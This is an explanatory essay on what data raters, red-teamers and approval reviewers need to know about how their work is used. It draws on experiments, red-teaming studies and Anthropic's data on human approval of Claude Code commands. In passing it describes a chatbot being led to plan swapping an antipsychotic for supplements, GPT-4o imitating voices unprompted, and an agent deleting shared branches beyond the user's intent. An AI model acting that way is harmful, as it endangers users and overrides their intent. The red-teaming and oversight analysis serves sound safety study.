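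Research ethics comes closest to requiring disclosure of the purpose. Under the Common Rule, which governs much federally funded research on people in the United States, researchers must normally explain a study's purposes before people agree to participate, though ethics boards can waive or change this requirement in some cases. The rule protects people whom researchers are studying, so it could cover labelers in an experiment about how people label images, but usually not someone who labels trucks for a researcher interested only in the trucks.

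## Do people judge less responsibly when they are one contributor among many?

People may act on the excuse that "the software would have worked without me," even if it is a poor one for someone who knowingly helped with a project like Maven. In several experiments, people became less generous or made less effort when they knew that others were also contributing. None of these experiments tested whether their judgments became less accurate, which a client buying labels would most want to know.

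The fact at issue is part of the aggregation rule. It is pivotality, the degree to which one person's judgment determines the outcome.

### An algorithm that learned to divide money

In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) had students in Frankfurt train an algorithm to divide money between two people. Each participant first earned 1,200 points by doing five tedious searches through a grid of zeros and ones. Everyone did the same work, so nobody had a better claim to the money. The researchers then paired the participants at random and gave one person in each pair, the dictator, the power to divide the money.

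In each of 30 rounds, the dictator chose between two ways to divide points. The selfish option always gave the dictator at least as much as the altruistic one. One randomly chosen round counted for pay, at one euro per 100 points. An algorithm then made a 31st choice by predicting, from its training data, which option the dictator would pick. That choice determined about half of what each person earned, and the dictators knew about it before they started.

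The groups differed in who trained the algorithm:

| Who trained the algorithm | Dictators | Selfish choices, all rounds | Selfish choices when the partner would lose by them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dictator alone | 34 | 70.3% | 66.0% |
| The dictator and one other person | 34 | 77.3% | 80.1% |
| The dictator and 99 other people | 29 | 79.2% | 80.3% |
| The dictator alone, but for a different pair | 30 | 70.9% | 68.5% |

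The last column is more informative because it counts only rounds in which the dictator gained from the selfish option and the partner lost. In some other rounds, the selfish option was better for both people.

Klockmann and colleagues also estimated how much dictators cared about their partner's money. When the dictator was the richer of the two, they modeled the dictator's satisfaction as

$$U = (1-\beta)\,\pi_{\text{dictator}} + \beta\,\pi_{\text{partner}}$$

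where π is each person's payoff and β is the weight on the partner's. A dictator with these preferences gives up a euro only if the partner gains more than (1 − β)/β euros. The estimate of β was 0.39 for dictators who trained the algorithm alone and 0.25 for those who trained it with 99 others. So a typical dictator in the first group would give up a euro if the partner gained about €1.50, while one in the second would want the partner to gain almost €3.

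### Was it responsibility or money?

Adding 99 other trainers made each dictator less responsible for what the algorithm did, but it also left them with less to gain from teaching it to be selfish. A dictator who trained it alone could expect to gain from a selfish choice in the current round and again in round 31. A dictator who supplied 1% of the data had almost no influence over round 31, and might have taken more in the earlier rounds to make up for it.

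The dictators who trained the algorithm for a different pair help separate these explanations. Their choices had no effect on their own pay in round 31, so financially they were in nearly the same position as the dictators with 99 fellow trainers. But each of them alone decided how the algorithm would treat two other people. If losing financial influence had made people more selfish, these dictators should have chosen the selfish option about 79% of the time. They chose it 70.9% of the time, almost exactly as often as dictators who trained the algorithm for themselves.

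With about 30 people in each group, the difference between 70.3% and 70.9% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so money could still have had some effect. Comparing 70.9% with 79.2% is more useful because those two groups had similar financial incentives but very different responsibility. By a rough calculation from the published standard errors, that gap is a little more than twice its standard error, so responsibility is the better explanation. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval's *Artificial intelligence, distributional fairness, and pivotality* (2025, *European Economic Review* version) reaches the same conclusion and also rules out effects on people outside the pair as the cause.

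It is less clear whether sharing responsibility made people selfish or having sole responsibility made them unusually generous. Both groups who trained the algorithm alone put a small positive weight on their partner's payoff even when the partner was already richer, which Klockmann and colleagues say is unusual. The experiment had no group that divided money without training anything, so we don't know how these students would normally have behaved. A developer with hundreds of raters can't make any of them solely responsible. If sole responsibility made people more generous, the developer is missing a benefit rather than causing a harm.

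The experiment has other limitations. The participants were mostly economics students who earned about €14 for 45 minutes. The researchers collected data from 61 dictators who shared the training with one other person, but analyzed only the 34 who took part in the same period as the other groups. When they adjusted for age, gender, field and length of study, the differences were significant only at the 10% level. Everyone knew they were training an AI, so the experiment tests the effect of pivotality, not the effect of knowing the purpose, which Treiman, Ho and Kool tested.

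A dictator's choice also has no correct answer. A rater's selfish choice is usually to save time, for instance by skimming the ginkgo answer instead of checking it. People who take a little more money when they feel less responsible may also check answers a little less carefully, but this experiment can't show that they do.

### Does it matter how many others there are?

Sharing the training with one other person had almost the same effect as sharing it with 99, even though each person's influence was 50% in the first case and 1% in the second. People may respond mainly to whether the decision is theirs alone, rather than to how much influence they have. The comparison isn't perfect, because the algorithm trained by two people also affected a second pair's earnings.

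People's expectations of the other contributors may matter too. After making their choices, dictators in three of the groups guessed what an algorithm trained by other people would do in three situations. Those who expected more selfish choices from it had made more selfish choices themselves, though the link was not significant among those with 99 fellow trainers. Klockmann and colleagues suggest that people who know they don't matter need no further excuse to be selfish. The evidence for that is thin, because the samples are too small to show that the link differed between groups. Each additional selfish choice that dictators expected went with a rise of 5.3 percentage points in their own selfish choices if they had 99 fellow trainers and 7.6 points if they had one. The link may also exist because selfish people assume that others are like them.

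### Telling people that their choices affect others

*Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, a companion paper by Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), used the same game to test whether telling people whom their choices will affect could counteract this. Thirty-four dictators learned that their choices would train an algorithm for a pair of strangers who would take part later, as well as for their own pair. They behaved no differently from the same comparison group as before, the 34 dictators who trained an algorithm alone for their own pair.

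For a further 30 dictators, the researchers added a financial link to the strangers, but this made no difference either. Each dictator would later receive half of what the algorithm gave the future dictator, and each partner would receive half of what it gave the future partner.

Dictators did become fairer when they might end up in their partner's position. A group of 31 faced a 50% chance that the later payments would be swapped, giving them half of the future partner's money instead. These dictators more often chose the option with the larger total, even when it cost them money, and more often gave up money to reduce inequality. When they were poorer than their partner under both options, they chose the selfish option less often.

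Self-interest can explain only part of this. A dictator was paid for one of the first 30 rounds, for round 31, and through a later payment worth about half as much as either of the others. Only the later payment could be swapped, and only half the time, so about 90% of a dictator's expected pay came from the dictator's side of the division. Klockmann and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about their own position led people to step back from their immediate interests. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in the *Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization*, also report that people became more generous only when they risked being harmed themselves.

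The result is discouraging for a client who plans to tell raters only that "patients will rely on this." But the experiment diluted this message. Dictators learned that their choices would affect strangers, but also that the strangers' algorithm would give equal weight to a future dictator's choices. The researchers also chose their group sizes to detect an effect of about seven percentage points, so they could easily have missed a smaller one.

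A client can't make raters depend on the chatbot they are training, but it can ask them to imagine depending on it. OpenAI did this when it told InstructGPT's labelers to picture needing help with the task themselves. This experiment doesn't show whether imagining a risk works as well as bearing one.

### Bystanders

Psychologists have studied the same tendency in emergencies. In 1968 John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom, each alone in a room. One of the other speakers, actually a recording, seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before it ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were. Darley and Latané explained this as diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to feel less responsible when others share in producing an outcome.

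The original groups were small, with only 13 students each in two of the three, but later experiments mostly support the finding. In 2011, Peter Fischer and colleagues combined studies with more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation on average. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies.

Other researchers doubt that crowds leave victims without help in real life. Richard Philpot and colleagues studied security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in three cities. At least one bystander stepped in during about nine out of ten conflicts, and this was more likely when more people were present.

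These findings are compatible because a victim can be about as likely to get help from a group even when each person in it is less likely to act. If five people each have a 31% chance of helping, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one helps is 84%, almost the same as for Darley and Latané's lone listeners.

Labels are different because one careful person out of five doesn't settle a majority vote. Suppose a rater working alone judges 85% of answers correctly. If five raters each judge 80% correctly and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. If diffusion of responsibility lowers each rater's accuracy to 70%, the majority is right 84% of the time, and the client has paid five people for slightly worse results than one would have given. So a small loss of care does little harm, but a large one can cancel the whole benefit of extra raters.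 The loss is worse when raters cut the same corner. If they all save time by choosing the longer answer, they will make the same mistakes, and no majority will correct them. (Two managers who must both sign off on a release can rely on each other in a similar way.)

### "One among hundreds"

Kaufman, Flanagan and Punjasthitkul ran the experiment most like ordinary labeling, using an image-tagging game. In their first study, players wrote fewer tags after an invitation to join a growing community. The researchers suspected social loafing, or making less effort when a group pools its work. For their second study, they put the game on a university library's website and randomly showed 163 visitors one of four invitations.

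| Invitation | Average number of tags | Chose to play again |
|---|---|---|
| No message about other players | 10.2 | 33% |
| A growing community | 8.3 | 21% |
| A growing community, and "one among hundreds of players to tag this image" | 7.4 | 17% |
| A growing community, and "one of the few players among hundreds to tag this image" | 11.9 | 51% |

Stressing that many people were tagging an image reduced the number of tags by about a quarter, and stressing how few had tagged it increased the number by about a sixth. Kaufman and colleagues call this a "redundancy paradox" because a project needs several people to tag each image so that it can compare their answers, but people do less when they know others are tagging the same image.

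The researchers couldn't rule out that some people in this study played several times or in groups. The published statistics are also inconsistent, since the averages and standard deviations imply a test statistic of about 23, but the paper reports 2.78. As in the first study, the researchers did not check the quality of the tags.

### What to tell raters about their influence

Raters might become less careful if a client truthfully tells them how small a share of the data each label is. OpenAI's labelers ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT's reward model, so the ranking for one prompt was about 0.003% of the data. In a larger project, each label could be one of a million.

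Withholding the number of raters may not help much. Most raters must realize that other people do the same work, so they already don't feel solely responsible. If they react as the dictators in Frankfurt did, most of the harm comes from knowing that anyone else is involved, and the exact number adds little. But the tagging game suggests that withholding the number could help, since visitors to a library website could presumably guess that other people played, yet a reminder still reduced their effort. A reasonable compromise is to give the number in the project description, where anyone can find it, without repeating it on every screen.

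A label's share of the data is also a poor measure of its influence. If only 12 of the 33,000 prompts concern movement disorders, a labeler who judges one of them supplies a twelfth of the direct evidence on that subject. A small share can have a large effect when many people use the product. If a chatbot answered ten million medical questions and each of the 33,000 rankings had an equal effect, one ranking would account for about 300 answers. Training doesn't divide influence this evenly, but "one of 33,000 rankings behind ten million answers" is still a fairer description of a labeler's contribution than "0.003%."

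When several people judge the same item, the client can explain how many there are and what happens when they disagree. Suppose five raters decide by majority. One rater's vote changes the result only if the other four split evenly. If each of the four is equally likely to vote either way, as might happen on a difficult item, they split evenly 38% of the time. If each has a 90% chance of giving the usual answer, as might happen on an easy item, they do so 5% of the time. To encourage care where it is most useful, a client could truthfully say, "Five people judge each answer, and on difficult ones your vote will often decide the result."

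Some raters may not welcome that. Klockmann and colleagues cite an experiment by Björn Bartling and colleagues in which people voted strategically to avoid casting the deciding vote for an unpopular result. A rater whose judgment could be decisive might likewise mark a tie or choose whatever seems safest. The message could also backfire if the client paid only for majority answers.

A client could also send disputed answers to a specialist. If one of five raters has nursed patients with tardive dyskinesia, that rater would then know that an objection could matter even if the other four disagreed. But this is expensive, because if each rater has a 90% chance of giving the usual answer, at least one of the five will disagree on 41% of items. Sending only three-to-two splits would reduce that to 8%, but the specialist would not see the nurse's lone objection. Asking raters to mark the objections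 they feel sure about, and reviewing only those, might be a cheaper way to catch it.

Finally, a client can hold raters individually responsible for their work even though they share influence over the result. The client can tell them, "We check a sample of everyone's answers," which is true on many projects and doesn't exaggerate anyone's importance. Chandler and Kapelner's experiment gives some reason to expect this to work, because the workers who became careless in it knew that nobody would look at their labels.

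No one seems to have properly tested any of these statements with paid raters. Klockmann and colleagues recommend reminding contributors that every decision matters even when an algorithm combines it with many others, but no group in their experiment got this reminder. The closest thing to a test is the invitation to be "one of the few players", which increased the number of tags. However, the researchers used the same four images with every invitation, so that message and "one among hundreds" probably weren't both accurate. A client who used the "few players" message would need to make sure it was true.

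A better experiment would give paid raters items with known answers and decide each one by majority vote among five people. Some raters would hear nothing about their influence, some would hear what share of the data they supply, and others would hear how many people judge each item and how a single vote can decide it. Only the description would vary, so every message would be true. The researchers could compare the groups' accuracy, especially on difficult items, where one rater's vote is most likely to decide the result.

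## What red-teamers need to know about how their findings are used

A red-teamer can have more influence than any single rater over what a developer learns. If one of five raters skims the ginkgo answer, the other four may still notice the problem. But red-teamers choose what to look for, and a fault that none of them thinks of may stay hidden until a user runs into it. A red-teamer who misunderstands how the developer will use the findings can work carefully and still give the developer the wrong evidence.

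No published experiment seems to have compared human red-teamers who knew what would happen to their findings with others who didn't, when both groups tested the same system under the same instructions. The evidence comes from interviews, testers' own accounts, a developer's description of its methods, and a simulation with AI attackers.

### One bad conversation, four uses

The red-teamer who posed as a patient got the chatbot to plan a switch from an antipsychotic to supplements. If this tester has time for another 100 conversations, the best way to use them depends on what the developer will do with the results.

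If the developer wants to train a filter, it needs conversations with other drugs, other supplements, other languages, and patients who explain themselves badly. A hundred near-copies of the first conversation would add very little. The developer also needs harmless conversations that look similar, such as a patient asking whether ginkgo is safe alongside a prescription. Otherwise the filter may learn to block every mention of supplements.

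To publish a failure rate, the developer needs conversations like the ones users have, and someone who is hunting for failures can't supply them. If 30 of the 100 attempts succeed, that doesn't mean the chatbot gives dangerous advice to 30% of patients. Switching to ordinary conversations would help, but 100 is too few. If the chatbot failed in 1% of ordinary conversations, a tester who tried 100 would still have a 37% chance of seeing no failures. To rule out a rate of one in 1,000 or higher with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 3,000 representative conversations without a single failure.

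Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate means little until someone has defined which attacks it covers, under what conditions, and what counts as success. The rate also depends on how many attempts are allowed. If a request has a 2% chance of producing a harmful answer each time, 50 independent attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Two developers with equally safe chatbots could therefore accurately report 2% and 64% if one allowed a single attempt and the other allowed 50.

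One severe failure may be enough for a release decision if engineers can reproduce it, so the tester should repeat the same conversation, perhaps 20 times, on the version the developer intends to release. It would also be worth asking a psychiatrist how dangerous the plan in the conversation is.

The developer may also record the finding without acting on it. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, describes red-teaming as "the last pass" before release. Development is usually complete by then, so acting on a finding can mean expensive rework. Some organizations also test only as much as outside authorities require, for instance by checking whether a chatbot produces words from a list of sensitive terms. The conversation about antipsychotics might not contain any of those words. A tester who knew how little the developer could still change might concentrate on faults it could fix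 before release, or decline the job.

### How instructions steer the search

Red-teamers' instructions vary widely. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them carried out by people. Some instructions were a single line, others ran to several hundred words, and some never explained what would count as harm.

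To find out how much this matters, the researchers took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote them to cover three types of harm at three levels of detail. They gave the 45 versions to an AI attacker and tried the resulting 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time under the broadest instructions, 16.1% under more specific ones and 17.3% under the most specific.

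The type of harm made a bigger difference. A typical change in the harm named in the instructions multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, while a typical change of target model multiplied them by about 1.31. Those changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. The type of harm therefore mattered nearly as much as the target model, though the comparison is rough because it covers only three types of harm and five models. Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed".

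Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples (21.7% vs. 14.4%) and less often when they defined the harm (15.1% vs. 18.7%). But these features varied only between the five original sets of instructions, so other differences between the sets could explain the results.

The simulation had no human testers, and it varied the task given in the instructions but not what the attacker knew about later use. A person who knows that a finding will be used to train a filter may well search differently from one who expects it to be used to decide on a release, but this experiment didn't test that.

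### What OpenAI tells outside testers

Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, list what OpenAI's instructions to outside experts might contain:

- what the model or product does, including known abilities and limits
- the safeguards already in place, where there are any
- the risks that OpenAI wants tested first
- how to use the testing interface and record results

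For exploratory work, OpenAI often gives testers open-ended instructions and lets them test as they choose. The method the paper describes doesn't include telling testers what safeguards OpenAI is still planning, what it intends to say publicly about the testing, or whether it will report back to them, though OpenAI may tell some testers these things anyway.

Testers also need to know which version of the model they have. OpenAI may give them an early model without safeguards, one with some safeguards, one that is nearly ready, or the product that customers already use. An early version helps testers learn what the model could do if the safeguards failed. But some of its faults will be gone by release, so the conversation about antipsychotics might only confirm that OpenAI needs the filter it is already building. The same conversation with the finished product would be much more alarming,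 though that result can also go out of date because developers keep changing their models after release.

OpenAI has turned some red-teamers' findings into safeguards and tests. When people testing GPT-4o's speech found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked, OpenAI used their data to build protections and tests that detect when the model departs from its assigned voice. For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts based on the testers' own, then used the larger set to check whether the system refused or safely rewrote forbidden requests. A DALL-E 3 tester who knew that GPT-4 would write variations might have spent less time writing them and more time looking for new kinds of failure.

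### Testers' accounts of GPT-4, and a later evaluation

Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI for about two months in 2022, gave an unusually detailed public account in 2023. Labenz recalled that testers got little guidance and that OpenAI said little about the safeguards it was planning. The safeguards in a version that was supposed to be safer were easy to get around. Labenz took these worries to a member of OpenAI's board, and OpenAI then removed Labenz from the program. Labenz later took a more favorable view of how OpenAI had handled the release.

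This is one person's testimony, but it suggests that secrecy can cause a problem developers may overlook. Testers who don't know what safeguards are coming can't tell whether the developer has missed a serious flaw or is still working on it. They may raise the alarm about a flaw that the developer is already fixing, or keep quiet about one that the developer hasn't noticed.

Aviv Ovadya, another GPT-4 tester, argued in *Wired* in 2023 that finding a model's faults wasn't enough, and that people should also use the same models to protect the institutions the models might damage. A list of bad outputs doesn't help much with that, so testers would need to know early if protecting institutions was part of the goal.

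Some outside evaluators have since had much more information. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the evaluation organization METR got access to the model's reasoning and to OpenAI's answers to questions about its training. METR wrote its own public report, in which it disclosed that its conclusions relied partly on those answers and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. Because METR wrote the report, it knew what claims its tests would be used to support. Contractors who submit transcripts usually don't get to write the conclusions drawn from them.

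### The case for telling testers less

Telling red-teamers about safeguards could narrow what they test. A tester who hears that a filter blocks advice about stopping medication may skip the subject and miss gaps in the filter. Another may spend all day trying to beat the filter and ignore subjects that have no protection. But testers who don't know about the safeguards may waste time rediscovering what the developer already knows.

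A developer could tell half the testers about the safeguards and compare what the two groups find, or tell all of them halfway through testing. The first option would also provide some of the missing experimental evidence, at almost no extra cost if the developer is hiring several testers anyway.

Confidentiality is another reason to tell testers less. A developer may not want competitors to hear about an unreleased product, much as clients hide their plans from data workers. Ahmad and colleagues add that testers who get early access may gain an unfair advantage in their own research or business, and that publicizing a way to produce harmful content could help people misuse a model. These are good reasons to limit what testers may repeat and to withhold some product details from them. But a developer can still tell testers that their findings will be used to decide whether to release the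 model, since this reveals very little.

### When a short test becomes an assurance

Developers also use red-teaming to show that their products are safe. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues point out in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) that red-teaming reassures the public, governments and investors. OpenAI, for example, featured its red-teaming prominently when it announced Sora, its video generator. The researchers draw on their earlier work and did not study how accurate such announcements are.

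A true statement about testing can easily mislead. "Outside experts tested the chatbot's medical advice" would be true if two doctors had spent an afternoon questioning an early version in English, but many readers would imagine something more thorough. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) describes an experiment in which 14 of the 20 participants said that a 45-minute session was too short and were disappointed that they couldn't continue.

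Testers who don't know that a developer will make such a statement can't object to it beforehand. If they find out later, a non-disclosure agreement may stop them from correcting it. Gillespie and colleagues note that employees who red-team their own company's products may face the same restriction, and may not be able to refuse the work.

This is the best argument for telling testers about the intended use, and it holds whether or not telling them would help them find more faults. It doesn't require giving every tester a veto over a release. The developer could show testers the sentences that describe their work and let them correct mistakes before publication. It could also publish how long they tested, which version they had and what they were asked to look for. Feffer and colleagues recommend disclosing the instructions, or at least their main features if the full text could help someone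 misuse a model.

### Warning testers about disturbing material

Before accepting a job, red-teamers also need to know what they may have to read or write. For *Locating Risk* (2025), Qian, Shaw and colleagues interviewed 23 people who design crowdsourced tasks with sensitive content, nine of whom had asked workers to write prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The designers had no common standard for warnings. Some named the material and described how it might affect people, while others thought an ordinary task description or a keyword such as "toxicity" was enough. One assumed that regular internet users had already seen this kind of material.

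Few of them expected any consequences for leaving out a warning. One said their company had a policy on informing workers but wouldn't discipline anyone for ignoring it. Another told workers they could leave at any time without penalty, but those who left early weren't paid.

The designers disagreed about whether warnings improve the data. One had noticed more short, vague answers after failing to warn workers properly. Others worried that a warning would put people off or influence their answers. These are the designers' impressions, which the interviews don't test. The worry about influencing answers applies less to red-teaming than to labeling. A warning might change people's reactions in a study of spontaneous responses to hate speech, but someone asked to make a chatbot produce hate speech has to know the subject anyway.

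*Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) reports a similar conflict. Workers want clear information and control over what they see, task designers fear losing participants or data quality, and platforms also want to limit their legal liability.

Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024) describes WellLabeled, a project by four Stanford students. Turkopticon, a worker-run nonprofit, told them about a worker who unexpectedly had to classify images of suicide, without guidance or a chance to consent. The students recommended telling workers at the start what an assignment involves and letting them move to less toxic projects. They also suggested that red-teaming might give workers more agency than content moderation does.

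### What the work does to testers

That agency can make the work harder to live with, because red-teamers have to produce the harmful material themselves. *AURA* (2024) found that the better people were at red-teaming a model, the worse they could feel about what they had made it produce. One red-teamer said a prepared list of prompts was reassuring because they hadn't come up with the prompts themselves. Only nine of the 67 content workers surveyed and seven of the 22 interviewed were red-teamers, so the study shows that these reactions can happen but is weaker evidence of how common they are.

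*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* found something similar when people tried to draw out stereotypes about their own group. Their distress increased and their regard for the group fell. Those who did better at the task also tended to suffer more psychological harm, though this is a correlation among only 20 people. Five reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. A developer that recruits testers because they belong to a stereotyped group should tell them about this risk beforehand.

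Not everyone finds the work distressing. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) notes that participants in an Anthropic red-teaming study felt positive about their tasks. But it also quotes two testers, Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who wrote in the *Boston Globe* in 2024 that the work "takes a deep emotional toll" and will never be finished.

Pendse and colleagues looked for remedies in professions with similar strains, including acting, therapy and war photography. They recommend regularly telling red-teamers what their work achieved, such as the safety features it led to. They base this partly on interviews with content moderators, who felt most motivated when they knew they had helped someone, such as a child in danger, but rarely heard how a case ended.

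The idea is plausible and easy to try, but nobody seems to have tested it on red-teamers. The effect may depend on the news. A tester who hears that the chatbot no longer tells patients to replace antipsychotics with supplements has reason to feel that the unpleasant conversations were worthwhile. A tester who hears that the developer released the chatbot unchanged may feel worse than if they had heard nothing, but would at least know what they were being asked to do next time.

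## What approval reviewers need to know before they sign off

A red-teamer's transcript has no effect until someone who can refuse approval acts on it. Approval reviewers have that power, but many don't know exactly what they are approving.

Reviewers need to know what is at stake and how their decision will be combined with others', including who else checks and who makes the final decision. Most experiments on approval vary something narrower, such as whether anyone will look at how the reviewer decided or how much work it takes to say no.

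### Three kinds of approval

Users who approve an AI agent's next action, officials who confirm an algorithm's recommendation about a person, and committees that clear a model for release all need answers to the same five questions. The table gives typical answers, though they vary between organizations.

| | Allowing an agent's next action | Confirming an algorithm's recommendation | Clearing a model for release |
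|---|---|---|---|
| What does the signature authorize? | This order for ginkgo, or every later order too | An inquiry into one person, or an immediate penalty | One version, with certain safeguards, for certain users |
| Can anyone undo it? | The user can often cancel an order, but may not be able to restore deleted files | An appeal may reverse it, perhaps after months without income | The company can withdraw a hosted chatbot, but not a model that people have downloaded |
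| Who else checks? | An automated filter, or nobody | A supervisor, who may assume the official looked closely | Test teams, executives and sometimes outside evaluators |
| What happens on refusal? | The agent stops, asks or tries another way | The official may have to write a justification | The launch slips, or someone senior overrules the committee |
| Who answers for an error? | Often the user | The agency, though colleagues may blame the official | The company, but rarely any one member |

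It can be hard for reviewers to tell whether an action is what they asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code, to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program). The agent listed the branches on a shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Someone who saw a request to "delete old branches" could easily approve it, believing it was what they had asked for. To decide properly, they would need to know which branches the agent would delete, where those branches were, and whether anyone had a copy.

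A release committee has a different difficulty, because its members usually see summaries of other people's work. In January 1986 NASA's managers cleared the space shuttle Challenger for a launch that killed seven astronauts. The presidential commission that investigated found that those who made the final decision did not know that engineers at the company that built the booster rockets had first recommended in writing against launching below 53°F, or that some of them still objected after their managers changed the recommendation. The commission thought the decision-makers would have been very unlikely to launch if they had known everything.

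A committee that reads "raters flagged 2% of medical answers as harmful" needs to know which version the raters saw, how sure they had to be before flagging an answer, and whether any testers still object to the release. Objections are the easiest of these to lose in a summary, because one red-teamer's objection barely changes an average.

### How often people say yes to an agent

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission to run a command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had earlier reported 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents.

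A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If only 3% of requests were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. A user may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they see danger in it. To find out whether people notice dangerous requests, someone has to plant some among the real ones.

Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous permission requests, using 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check that Anthropic offers as an alternative to manual approval blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early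 in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after they had answered 50 or more requests.

Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers weren't risking their own code. People may be more careful with their own work, but they may also be in more of a hurry to finish it. Even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss most of them.

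The testers probably didn't know what was at stake. A permission request shows a command and leaves the user to work out what it will do, while a plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends. This may partly explain why users reject so many more plans, though Anthropic didn't test it. A request that read "This deletes 14 branches from your team's server, and there is no backup" would give users the relevant fact without making them decode it. Asking less often would also help, so that a request was unusual enough to deserve attention.

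People can supervise an agent without approving each step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarizes a study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users let the agent run without approving each action but interrupted it more often. They seem to have watched for trouble instead of answering routine questions. The study only observed what users did, so we can't tell whether this prevented more harm. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems (the ones customers rely on) themselves. This advice is compatible with the experiment if people review better when they are asked rarely and know the case is serious, but the experiment didn't include people in that situation.

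### What a second signature adds

An organization that worries about careless approval may ask for two signatures. Suppose one reviewer misses 20% of faults. If a second reviewer is equally good and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4% of faults (0.2 × 0.2). The benefit depends heavily on both assumptions.

| Reviewers | Each catches | Faults that nobody catches |
|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 20% |
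| Two, working independently | 80% | 4% |
| Two, each relying on the other | 50% | 25% |
| Two, with 10% of faults hidden from both | 80% | 11% |

In the third row, each reviewer checks less carefully because they share responsibility, and the two together catch fewer faults than one careful reviewer. A second reviewer helps only if each still catches more than about 55% of faults, because two independent reviewers who each miss 45% together miss about 20%, the same as one careful reviewer.

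In the last row, neither reviewer has become less careful, but both read the same file, and 10% of faults don't appear in it. Each can still catch 80% of all faults by catching about 89% of the visible ones. Together they miss about 11% of all faults, made up of the hidden 10% and about 1% that were visible.

Anthropic's experiment gives a rough idea of how much human approval adds to an automated check. The check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those. If each command had needed approval from both, the number missed would have fallen only from 116 to 110. The testers did worse on the commands the check missed, catching about 5% of them, compared with 13.6% of all the dangerous commands.

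The best field evidence comes from hospitals. In a 2021 study, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine at a children's hospital. The hospital required a second nurse to check 3,563 of these doses. The nurses nearly always did something that counted as a double-check, but only 36 of the checks (1%) were independent. In more than 90% of cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the dose they had already worked out. Where the hospital required double-checking, the researchers found no significant link between double-checking and errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21).

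Where checking was optional, the doses that nurses chose to double-check had fewer errors (odds ratio 0.71). This may be because nurses who choose to double-check are more careful, or because a check works better when someone has a reason to want it. The study observed too few truly independent checks to show much about them.

A small randomized trial with simulated patients was more encouraging. Douglass and colleagues reported in 2018 that double-checking raised the share of nurses who noticed a wrong vial from 54% to 100%, and the share who noticed a dose miscalculated for the patient's weight from 9% to 33%. A second check can help considerably when someone performs it, but two-thirds of the double-checks missed the miscalculated dose, which nobody could spot without redoing the arithmetic.

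The second reviewer should therefore see the evidence before seeing the first reviewer's decision, as Dror advises for forensic examiners. Giving reviewers separate duties, with one checking a chatbot's medical advice and the other checking its security, could also stop them from relying on each other, but then only one person would check for each kind of fault. If each reviewer catches 80% of faults, the organization would again miss 20%.

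### Does being answerable make reviewers more careful?

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that expecting to explain a decision makes people check more carefully only under fairly narrow conditions. People think more self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to someone who is well informed, cares about accuracy, and has a legitimate reason to ask. It also helps if they don't know that person's views, and if that person cares about how they reached the decision, not just how it turned out.

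People who know what their audience thinks tend to move toward that view. Members of a release committee may be in this position if they answer to a chief executive with a launch date. People who learn only after committing to a decision that they will be held accountable for it tend to defend it. Committee members are in this position if the company questions them only after an accident.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000) tested whether accountability reduces automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without adequate checking. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, people performed a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. They could miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it, or follow a bad instruction from the aid even though other instruments contradicted it. People held accountable for their overall performance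 or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of these mistakes.

The result is harder to reproduce with professionals. In a small study of airline pilots by the same group, telling pilots they were accountable made no clear difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. In another experiment, two-person crews were misled by the aid's mistakes as often as people working alone, which is another reason to doubt that a second signature necessarily helps.

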